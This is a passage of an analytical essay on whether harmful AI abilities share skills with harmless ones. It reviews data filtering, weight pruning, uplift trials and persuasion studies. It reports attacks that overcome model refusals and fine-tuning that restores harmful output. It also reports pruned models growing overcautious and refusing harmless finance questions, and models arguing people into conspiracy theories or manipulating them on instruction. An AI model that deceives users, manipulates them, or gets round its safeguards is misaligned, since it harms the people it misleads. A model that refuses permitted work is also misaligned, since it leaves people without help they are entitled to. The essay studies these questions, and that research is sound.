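The same asymmetry appears in laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five ordinary tasks, such as measuring small volumes accurately and keeping cells alive. Together the tasks stand in for a hazardous procedure in virology. All the participants could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time.

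Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, though this could still be chance) and got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It can't rule out a useful benefit, but one would have expected more from the models' very good results on written biology tests. Both groups said YouTube helped them more than any single AI model.

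A person who can't keep ordinary cells alive is unlikely to manage the hazardous version, which requires the same handling skills. Success with ordinary cells would be weaker evidence of danger, because Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials and tested the tasks separately, whereas someone with a harmful aim would have to obtain everything and join the steps together. A proxy can therefore be useful for ruling out a danger even when it leaves out much of what the harmful task requires.

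Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want researchers to test proxies before relying on them. They doubt that findings from harmless tasks carry over easily, because malicious work often involves hiding one's methods and exploiting weaknesses in a system. They propose a task-similarity index. Each task receives 18 ratings, for such things as complexity, knowledge of chemistry, the tools required and how easily others could detect it. One formula combines the ratings of two tasks into a similarity, S. Another turns S into the probability that the proxy is valid:

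P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59 S))

A safe task counts as a valid proxy for a dangerous one if the benefits people get from AI on the two tasks correlate at 0.25 or more. In a worked example, Vaccaro and colleagues compare planning the production of a harmless protein with planning how to acquire biological materials that someone could misuse. The two tasks have a similarity of 0.78, which gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid.

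So far the index is only a sketch. Vaccaro and colleagues chose the values 0.75 and 1.59 for illustration, and these would give even two tasks with a similarity of zero a 68% chance of passing. The similarity formula also needs fixing, because doubling all the weights on the ratings would halve the result. To estimate the real values, researchers would need results from both the safe tasks and the dangerous ones, which proxies are used to avoid running. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest starting with pairs of tasks that are similar and safe. That would help, but researchers would still have to extrapolate to the dangerous tasks.

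The two tasks in their example differ by no more than 0.1 on any rating of thinking or subject knowledge, but by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four ratings of risk, which include how reversible the results are and how far the harm could spread. Most of these risk ratings describe what happens if the task succeeds rather than what a person must know to do it, so an index of skill overlap should probably leave them out.

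## What is lost when harmful material is removed from a model?

Suppose a developer removes everything about poisons from a model's training data. If the model can still explain how to make a poison, it must be using ordinary chemistry. If it can't, but still does well at chemistry, at least part of the harmful ability was separate from the harmless one.

Both inferences depend on how cleanly the developer removes the material. If some of the dangerous text remains, the ability the model keeps will look like overlap. If the developer also removes a lot of harmless chemistry, the model may fail at tasks involving poisons because it lacks skills that every chemist uses. Testing the model on ordinary chemistry helps catch that second problem.

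### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of small language models. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it learns. The researchers trained every model from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so differences between the models should come from the text.

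O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list telltale terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Their strong filter dropped every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.4% of the web text that made up most of the training data, and 9.4% of the more specialised text used at the end of training. A weaker filter used a second program to check the flagged documents in the specialised text and restore the harmless ones. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

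The researchers tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge close to dangerous subjects. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these right, close to the unfiltered model's score of about 50%, the level at which the researchers stopped training it. So they dropped the questions that three other models had guessed correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also put 1,076 of the questions in a "cloze" format, which never shows the model the options together. Instead, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, adjust for the answer's length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice.

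The filtered models did no better than chance on the cloze questions. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the 868 multiple-choice questions, though the loss was less complete. O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss outside biology in tests of 53 other subjects and of common sense and reading. The filter was so broad that it probably removed a lot of harmless biology too, so the models may have lost some ordinary knowledge about microbes.

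Ren and colleagues found that general ability and WMDP biology scores have a very strong positive correlation across models, but the filtered models show that one can be high without the other.

The filtered models could still use the missing facts when given them. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers, choosing questions that would be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Filtering had removed a body of facts but left the general skill of finding an answer in a technical text.

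Even the cleaned-up questions seem to measure some general skill. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents with incorrect facts, then trained models on the result. They expected scores to fall, but the filtered models' scores often rose. Because the incorrect facts couldn't have taught the models the right answers, the researchers suspect that the biology-related text made them better at guessing.

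### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

A low score after attempted removal can mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model still has it but no longer produces it. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, helps tell these apart.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that alters a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity. Both methods lowered the WMDP scores. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The filtered models still scored low, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The articles evidently didn't contain the missing facts, or the filtered models would have learned them too. So circuit breaking must have left the facts in the model and only blocked their use.

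Fine-tuning on the hazardous documents themselves is a harder test. Other researchers had undone earlier safeguards with at most a few hundred steps of such training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and describe them as substantially resistant throughout. In a later study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues describe the same result less favourably. They say that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps, and estimate that this would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable documents.

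The filtered models needed training on the removed subject, and training on more general text was no substitute. For the question of overlap, this matters more than how much training they needed.

### Models that never saw a virus

Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on protein language models. These learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from sentences. During training, the model has to fill in some amino acids that the researchers have hidden.

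The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all known kinds of protein and others on all but viral proteins. Many of the excluded proteins come from viruses that infect only bacteria, so the experiment tests whether a subject, dangerous or not, can be separated from related ones.

Filtering made nearly all the models worse at filling in viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The researchers also asked the models to predict how mutations would affect a protein, then compared the models' rankings with laboratory measurements. Filtering lowered the largest model's rank correlation on viral proteins by 0.124.

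Comparing small models with large ones gives the most useful figures for overlap. Without filtering, going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation on viral proteins by 0.196. With filtering, it raised the correlation by 0.071, even though the larger model had never seen a protein labelled as viral. The two gains on other proteins were nearly identical (0.232 and 0.231). Roughly a third (36%) of the improvement on viral proteins therefore carried over from harmless ones. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%, and this version of the filter left in some non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones.

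In the larger models, filtering damaged predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of protein stability. This makes sense because every protein has to hold its shape, and a model can learn the rules for that from yeast or mouse proteins. How well a virus spreads or multiplies depends on things that yeast proteins did not evolve to do.

Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and filtering made hardly any difference for some other families. Filtering tended to reduce performance most on the families that the unfiltered models had learned best, and it can't remove an ability that a model would never have acquired. The small differences therefore shouldn't be read as overlap.

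Training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one high-end chip, which would cost $47 to $79. The training also made a medium-sized model slightly worse at other proteins, though by far less than it gained on viral ones.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The result for computer security looks quite different. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it didn't want the release to extend what freely available models can do.

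Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to exploit software flaws rising steadily during the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in an intermediate stage and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. It removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

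It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in widely used software. An agent receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to turn the flaw into a working attack. The uncut version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81%. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3%.

So about five-sixths of the improvement over K3 remained after the material that Moonshot had blamed for it was removed. Either most of the improvement came from general training in coding and problem-solving, or the cuts missed a lot of the relevant material. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* partly supports the first explanation, since it describes the new model as K3 with far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. But on one of Moonshot's own tests of long coding projects,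 the score rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%. One might have expected a bigger gain in coding if general training had raised the hacking score by almost 50 points, although percentages on different tests aren't comparable and many of the hacking tasks may have been only slightly too hard for K3.

The effect of the cuts may also be larger than it looks. The original model already scored close to 100%, which left little room for a difference to show. The share of tasks failed doubled after the cuts, from 9.5% to 19%. Harder tasks might have separated the two versions more clearly.

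K3 seems to be a counterexample to the overlap between harmful and harmless skills. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, another test of attacks on software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests why K3 was so much weaker on this test than on general tasks. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a model trained that way would see plenty of good programming and very little hacking. If this explanation is right, general programming skill alone did not give K3 the harmful skill.

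Kimi K3.1 Pro makes that explanation less convincing. Its developers withheld security material during the later training as well, and its hacking score still more than doubled. A shortage of examples can't have been the only thing limiting K3. Perhaps K3 lacked a skill that a model can also learn by practising on difficult but harmless programs.

### Facts and problem-solving

Facts should be easier to remove than skills, because a model can't use reasoning to recover a fact like a stranger's telephone number or the result of an experiment from 1974. But a model that has never read about an attack may still discover it by reasoning about what the program does, just as a good programmer can find a mistake nobody has written about, because the mistake is there in the code.

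Before accepting this as the explanation, one should notice how much else differs between the experiments.

| | Language models without dangerous biology | Protein models without viruses | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 6.9 billion | 8 million to 3 billion | About 3 trillion |
| Stages filtered | All of training | All of training | Later stages only |
| What the test supplies | A question | A protein sequence | The program, its source code and a hint |
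| What the test requires | Mostly recall | Prediction | Working out an attack |
| Effect | Chance level on cloze questions | Correlation lower by 0.124 in the largest model | Score down from 90.5% to 81% |

The timing of the filtering may matter most. Kimi K3.1 Pro starts from the same base model as K3, and that base had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about computer security before the stages that Moonshot filtered. The equivalent experiment in biology would take a model already trained on text about viruses and remove such text only from its later training, and nobody would expect that to erase what the model had already learned.

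Moonshot's test is also open-book, since the agent gets the source code and a hint about where to look. The biology models did well on open-book questions too, so the contrast may be due less to the difference between biology and hacking than to how much information the test supplies. If Moonshot had asked for details of past security flaws from memory, removing the harmful material might have lowered scores much more.

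Differences in model size are enormous, but they are a less likely explanation. Among the protein models, filtering did more damage as the models grew, because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins than the filtered ones. This suggests that larger models don't simply work out what they haven't read, though it is unknown whether the trend continues up to trillions of parameters.

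The distinction between facts and problem-solving still seems broadly right to me, mainly because of the open-book biology questions. Models that failed when they had to recall the biology succeeded when they only had to read it. In the earlier chemical weapon example, filtering could remove the few specialised facts, but it couldn't remove the ordinary chemistry without making the model worse at chemistry in general.

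### Removing weights instead of text

One can also look for the harmful ability inside a finished model and try to cut it out, rather than change what the model reads during training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports doing this, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, all three of which had been trained to follow instructions and behave safely. The paper compares the method to studies of brain injuries, in which doctors learn what a region does from what a patient can no longer do.

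The method has five steps.

1. Collect harmful requests, together with the responses that the model gives when its refusals have been overcome.
2. For each response, calculate the loss, L = −log P(response | request). The more probable the model finds the response, the lower the loss.
3. Give each weight W a score, I = W × ∂L/∂W, where ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Average the score over all the responses.
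4. Score every weight in the same way on ordinary, harmless tasks, but ignore whether the score is positive or negative.
5. Take the weights that do most to support harmful responses, leave out any that are also among the most important for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero. This is called pruning.

The score estimates the effect of removing a weight. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −W, so the loss should change by about −W × ∂L/∂W, which is −I. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the rate of change is −0.2. Then I is −0.1, and removing the weight would raise the loss by about 0.1, making the harmful response roughly 10% less probable. (A single weight in a real model has a much smaller effect.) A negative score therefore means that the weight helps to produce harmful responses. Weights with positive scores make such responses less likely, so the researchers keep them.

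Two settings control how many weights count as important for harmful responses and how many for ordinary tasks. Orgad and colleagues used separate data to choose the values that most reduced harmful output while preserving ordinary performance.

The pruning removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The pruned models then received harmful requests under several attacks that normally overcome refusals. A grading program scored each response from 0 to 1 for how willing and how specific it was, so an empty or useless answer scored low even if the model hadn't refused. Scores fell sharply for every model and every attack. Removing the same number of parameters at random had no such effect.

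The pruned models did nearly as well as before on most tests of code, mathematics, factual knowledge and reasoning. Their performance dropped most on following instructions, apparently because they had become overcautious. For example, they refused harmless questions about personal finance more often. When the researchers also removed a pruned model's ability to refuse, it often answered harmful requests with incoherent text, so refusals don't account for the whole effect of pruning.

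### Producing a response and knowing how

This looks like strong evidence against overlap, because if harmful responses used the same skills as harmless ones, it would be hard to remove them and leave the rest of the model almost untouched.

The method used by Orgad and colleagues partly determined what was lost. They deliberately spared the weights that mattered most for ordinary tasks, which largely protected whatever harmful and harmless responses share. They point out that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful responses but far from sufficient, since a model that kept only those weights would collapse.

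The weights also don't seem to hold knowledge of any particular harmful subject. When the researchers pruned weights they had identified using requests for malware, the models also became much worse at producing hate speech and instructions for physical harm. A loss of programming knowledge wouldn't explain this, since writing hate speech doesn't require any. But developers train models to refuse all of these requests.

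Evidence from different stages of training supports the same conclusion. A language model acquires most of its knowledge in the first stage, so if harmful know-how were stored separately, pruning should be able to isolate it in models that have completed only that stage. Orgad and colleagues found much less separation in those models, except in ones that already refused some requests. In OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published versions from each stage, separation beyond refusal appeared only when training began to teach the model to prefer good responses to bad ones. Mistral 7B Instruct, which had learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, showed no separation once the researchers disabled its refusals. Later versions of a model have also had more training of every kind, so the comparison isn't controlled. Still, the pattern across several families of models is hard to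 explain if the pruned weights contain know-how.

As a control, the researchers used the same method to try to isolate factual knowledge, but it did not separate from the model's other abilities. Filtering removed facts very neatly in the biology experiment because it kept them out before training, whereas this method tried to isolate them after the model had learned them. By then, facts from separate documents may be stored in weights that serve many other purposes.

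Pruned models could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain what was wrong with them. Orgad and colleagues take this as a sign that the underlying knowledge is intact, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Most people who can explain why forging a passport is wrong could not forge one. A model could likewise keep everything it needs to describe a danger but lose the details someone would need to cause it.

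The fine-tuning results are more persuasive. Training a pruned model on a few harmful requests and responses largely restored its harmful output. A few examples can't teach a model programming, chemistry and the other skills the test requests require, so most of that knowledge must have survived. The biology models, by contrast, needed thousands of training steps on the missing subject, as expected of models that had never learned it. Recovery after pruning was incomplete, and some retrained models produced text that looked like a harmful answer but had no usable content. Pruning may have destroyed a little know-how, or the short retraining may have taught the models only what such answers look like.

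The results suggest that Orgad and colleagues located part of the mechanism that produces responses to the kinds of request that models learn to refuse. They did not locate the knowledge of how to do harm, so their findings are compatible with nearly complete skill overlap. Two tasks can use the same knowledge even if safety training has given one of them a separate mechanism that controls whether the model responds.

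A pruned model that can't refuse would do badly on the harmful tasks in a comparison such as AgentHarm and well on their harmless counterparts, with a refusal rate close to zero. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that a well-behaved model really is less competent at harmful work, as the coupling view holds. But before the pruning, the same safety-trained model was fully capable of producing harmful responses once an attack had overcome its refusals. Safety training had made that ability easier to remove, but the researchers removed it by pruning.

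## Does persuading or deceiving people for harmful ends take a different skill?

In persuasion, the method can be wrong as well as the aim. A charity that invents a dying child to raise money for a real hospital has a good aim but a bad method. A swindler may tell a victim only the truth for weeks before asking for a loan. If any harmful work requires an ability that harmless work doesn't, harmful persuasion is a likely example.

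*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons to weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses their ability to reason. The table divides the methods a little further and compares each with honest work. The comparisons are based on common knowledge of these activities.

| Method | Honest work that uses a similar ability | What the honest work may not teach |
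|---|---|---|
| Arguing with true claims | Teaching, advocacy | Choosing true facts so that they mislead |
| Arguing with false claims | Writing fiction | Making false claims survive a listener's checks |
| Keeping up a deception | Bluffing games | Deceiving someone for weeks about something that matters to them |
| Exploiting a weakness | Therapy | Making the weakness worse |

### Talking people into and out of conspiracy theories

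The most useful experiments keep the same persuader and change only what it argues for.

 

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) tested only honest persuasion. Conversations with a chatbot lowered 2,190 American believers' confidence in a conspiracy theory by an average of 20%, according to Popular Science's *How an AI ‘debunkbot’ can change a conspiracy theorist’s mind*.

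Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four studies with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a language model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about 91% of the theories false.

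The first study used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an instruction to use only accurate arguments. The fourth used newer models, which were allowed to invent evidence. The table gives the average change in belief, in points.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
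|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from one. Claude Opus 4.6 moved people at least as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from one, despite its extensive safety training. The Claude result counts against the coupling view, but only if safety training gave Claude good values.

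A fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, lowered belief by 14 points when told to raise it. It followed the instruction in 21.4% of conversations and usually argued the opposite side, so its result reflects noncompliance rather than a lack of skill.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its effect in favour of the theories by about two-thirds and barely changed its effect against them. Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory at all. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Among conversations in which the model would have argued for either side, Costello and colleagues found a remaining gap of about 3 points between the two sides, which probably reflects how few true facts support a false theory.

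Equal average effects can hide differences. In the first study, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The fourth study also asked participants to write a social media post and say how likely they were to share it. Arguing against a theory changed what people would post roughly three times as much as arguing for it, counting only conversations in which the model followed its instructions. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. A test that graded the model on posts would have found a large gap between harmful and harmless persuasion, even though the model's average effects on belief were similar.

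Participants in these studies rated their beliefs right after the conversation. The researchers then had a model correct the false claims, which reduced belief to below its starting level. Correcting them was ethically right, but it means nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

### Information and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a model persuasive. They had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, then compared the participants' opinions with a control group's. With GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect on opinions remained a month later.

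The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's own moral values. Giving a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion.

When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other strategies. But the errors may be a by-product of making more claims rather than a reason the model was persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. They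 also found no sign, across all their conditions, that inaccurate claims persuaded people more than accurate ones did.

A teacher or campaigner also has to produce relevant information quickly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI models moved political opinion 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The AI's advantage disappeared after the debaters had about eight hours of coaching and the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length at human speed. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. An AI would probably use much the same ability to spread a conspiracy theory as it used to raise those donations.

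### Does truth give an advantage?

If false conclusions are harder to defend than true ones, a model could do worse at harmful persuasion whatever its values. The size of any advantage for true conclusions depends heavily on how one measures it.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz with two choices per question. People working alone got 70.2% right. That rose to 82.4% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one.

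People chose the answer Claude argued for 82% of the time when it was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong. Most of that gap comes from what people already knew. Compared with people working alone, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for a wrong one, which makes deception look slightly more effective. But people working alone gave far more right answers than wrong ones, so Claude had more right answers to change. It removed about 41% of the wrong answers and only 22% of the right ones, which makes truthful persuasion look more effective. None of these figures isolates Claude's skill, because people who know an answer are harder to persuade than people who are guessing.

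Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, took listeners' confidence into account. They pooled 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with someone's answer to a question about science, logic or probability. The model persuaded people 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. The estimated gap between these rates was about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their answer. It was 17 points among those who were 90% confident, mainly because people who were confident and right resisted persuasion. Being right gave the model no advantage when it stated an answer without discussing it.

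One of the questions shows how a false claim can be hard to defend. A sourdough starter doubles in size every day. On what day is it half as big as on day 10? The answer is day 9. If the starter measures 1 unit on day 1, it measures 16 on day 5, 256 on day 9 and 512 on day 10. A persuader assigned the wrong answer, day 5, will have trouble defending it if the listener asks about day 6, because a starter that was half its day-10 size on day 5 would reach its full day-10 size a day later.

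Models assigned the wrong answer to this question conceded in 54% of conversations. The sourdough question alone produced 48% of all the models' concessions, while 11 of the 30 questions produced none. The arithmetic explains the concessions better than a reluctance to mislead people, which would probably have spread them more evenly across the questions.

Varying the aim separately from the answer would make this clearer. Suppose a teacher asks a model to defend the wrong answer, day 5, so that pupils can practise finding the mistake, and a swindler asks it to explain the right answer, day 9, to win a victim's trust. If the model argues well only for the swindler, the difficulty lies in the false answer. If it argues well only for the teacher, the harmful aim may be affecting its competence. The swindler's plan is realistic, since in another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, a model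 that had been right in four conversations won the next disagreement 90% of the time, compared with 55% for a model that had been right in only two.

Truth is also hard to separate from what the model would say anyway. Jones and colleagues point out that their models could usually have given the right answer if asked neutrally, so the models may argue better for their own view. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already favoured, although their arguments for the other side received higher quality ratings. Even if models argue better for what they believe, this wouldn't connect competence with good values, because a malicious model with the same beliefs would have the same trouble defending day 5.

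### Keeping up a deception

A single lie requires little more than knowing the truth, as Plato's arithmetic example suggests. A long deception takes more skill. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) describes it as keeping up a consistent pretense throughout an interaction, which means remembering earlier lies and guessing what the other person suspects.

Researchers often study persuasion and deception with party games such as Werewolf, in which a few players secretly work against the rest and lie to hide it. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained to reason at length are often good at deceiving other players but worse at spotting deception. In one set of Werewolf games in *WOLF* (2025), some models were best at persuasion and others at deduction.

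Deception may therefore be partly separate from other kinds of reasoning. That doesn't make it a specifically harmful skill, because everyone playing these games has agreed to the lying. But the games are a poor guide to frauds that last for weeks, because a victim of fraud can phone the bank or ask a relative.

Honesty can also lower a score without lowering ability. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), researchers adjusted how honest a sales agent was while it tried to sell a product with known faults. The more honest agent sold less because it had given up a useful tactic. The coupling view makes the stronger claim that a well-disposed agent would sell badly even if it were trying to deceive.

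### Exploiting a weakness

Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence their views on public policy, investments or food supplements. In one condition, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. In another, they gave it the same hidden goal but instructed it not to deceive anyone.

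In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, compared with 8.8% otherwise. The extra manipulation made no significant difference to people's policy views or to what they agreed to do about them, but it had some effect on beliefs about investments and supplements. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, and making people doubt their surroundings was correlated with more, but the techniques may not have caused these differences. For example, a model might appeal to guilt because a conversation is already going badly.

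The experiment shows that crude pressure often adds little to ordinary persuasion, but it doesn't test the more worrying ability to find one person's weakness and use it against them. A therapist who notices that a patient is terrified of being abandoned has learned what a manipulator would want to know. The therapist tries to reduce the fear, whereas the manipulator has to increase it without driving the patient away. Of the methods considered here, exploiting a personal weakness seems most likely to require a skill that honest work doesn't teach, but a model could still learn a good deal about it from novels and the accounts of former victims.

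### Are good liars bad people?

Bad character may not make people better at deception. In *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015) had people lie to one another in groups. They found no evidence that people with the "Dark Triad" traits of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy lied more successfully. The better liars were also better at detecting lies.

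People with dark personality traits tend to lie more often. In *Dark personality traits and deception*, 74 of 751 people reported solving so many puzzles that the researchers classed them as liars. These 74 scored higher than the others on all the dark traits measured, though the correlations were weak, between 0.10 and 0.16. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* reviews research in which people with dark traits seem to be better liars by some measures of perceived skill, but are no better at lying undetected. It describes the mental abilities of good liars as even less well understood than their personalities, so it is unclear whether general intelligence helps people lie.

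In people, then, the traits that make someone willing to lie don't appear to make them good at it. This fits the distinction between willingness and ability in language models, but it is weak evidence about them. A human liar may have to control a nervous voice or face, which a model writing text doesn't have. The link between telling lies and detecting them also seems weaker in models, since some that deceive well in games are poor at detecting other players' deception.

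## Is skill overlap a confound, or is it what the orthogonality thesis says?

According to the objection from shared skills, the large overlap between harmful and honest work is a flaw in the comparison. A defender of the orthogonality thesis can reply that the overlap is what the thesis says. Bostrom writes that intelligent search for plans "can be performed in the service of any goal". The ability to find an address and write to it is a small example, since it serves a forger's customer as well as a tourist. On this view, it makes no sense to remove the shared skills from the comparison, because the point is to test whether the same skills can serve both kinds of goal.

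### A drug-design program with its objective reversed

The reply looks strongest when someone changes only a system's objective. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes such a case. The organisers of an arms control conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new medicines, to talk about how people could misuse the technology. To prepare, the company took a program that penalised toxicity in candidate drugs and made it reward toxicity instead. Within hours, the program had generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. The company made none of them, so the exercise tested only the program's ability to search for harmful molecules.

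The overlap was almost certain to be large, because a program can avoid poisonous molecules only if it can predict which ones are poisonous. Aristotle gives a similar example, in which a doctor who knows what health is can work out what disease is.

Armstrong explains why the objective is easy to swap in some systems. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an agent built around one chooses the action it expects to score highest. The orthogonality thesis is trivially true of such agents, because a programmer can replace the function and keep the rest. But Armstrong points out that many designs, including neural networks and human beings, have no separate utility function to replace. The drug-design program shows that one search procedure can be used for opposite goals, but it is weak evidence about systems in which goals and knowledge are mixed together.

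*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models are of this mixed kind. They learn from human arguments, which carry human values, and training favours answers that satisfy users. Such answers usually have to be both correct and morally acceptable, so the paper concludes that knowledge and values are not orthogonal in language models.

This is a reasonable account of how models answer by default, but it doesn't show that their abilities can be used only for good ends. GPT-4o learned to persuade from the same mixture of facts and values, yet Costello and colleagues found that it could argue people into conspiracy theories about as well as out of them. Even if knowledge and values were inseparable in language models, the orthogonality thesis could still be true, because it is about which agents are possible, not what every method of building them can produce.

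### Could any score count against the thesis?

If "intelligence" means skill that serves any goal, equal scores can't support the thesis, because unequal scores couldn't count against it. Suppose a fully compliant model scored 80% on harmless tasks and 40% on equally difficult harmful ones. A defender could say that the model lacked something other than intelligence on the harmful tasks. Bostrom could give a similar answer, because he allows that even a superintelligent agent might not be fully rational about means and ends in every domain.

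Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia entry setting out AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's views, takes the riskier position that the thesis is supposed to be "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition". In its strong form, the thesis holds that an agent with a given goal is no harder to make than the goal is to achieve. Some goals are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even. But if a goal is achievable, wanting it should not make an agent less intelligent.

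According to the entry, the strong form would be false if an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake had to be slightly less intelligent than one that makes them for pay, because otherwise it would notice that its goal was pointless. AgentHarm can't produce this result, because all its agents are doing what a user asked. It has no agent that wants forged passports for their own sake to compare with one that orders them on request.

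### Three separate claims

This is the main weakness in the defender's reply. The thesis concerns final goals, whereas the scores come from assigned tasks. The word "orthogonality" makes it easy to run together three claims that need different evidence:

- **Skills are neutral.** The ability to plan, write or program serves harmful and harmless ends equally well. This is the neutrality view.
- **A harmful agent could be just as capable.** An agent with harm as its final goal could be as intelligent as one with a good final goal.
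- **Intelligence does not push agents towards moral goals.** This denies the convergence view, on which sufficiently intelligent agents come to have moral goals.

Equal scores are direct evidence that skills are neutral, but only for the skills a benchmark tests and at the difficulty it tests. Success at short errands with a search engine and an email account is weak evidence that an AI could carry out a fraud that lasts for months.

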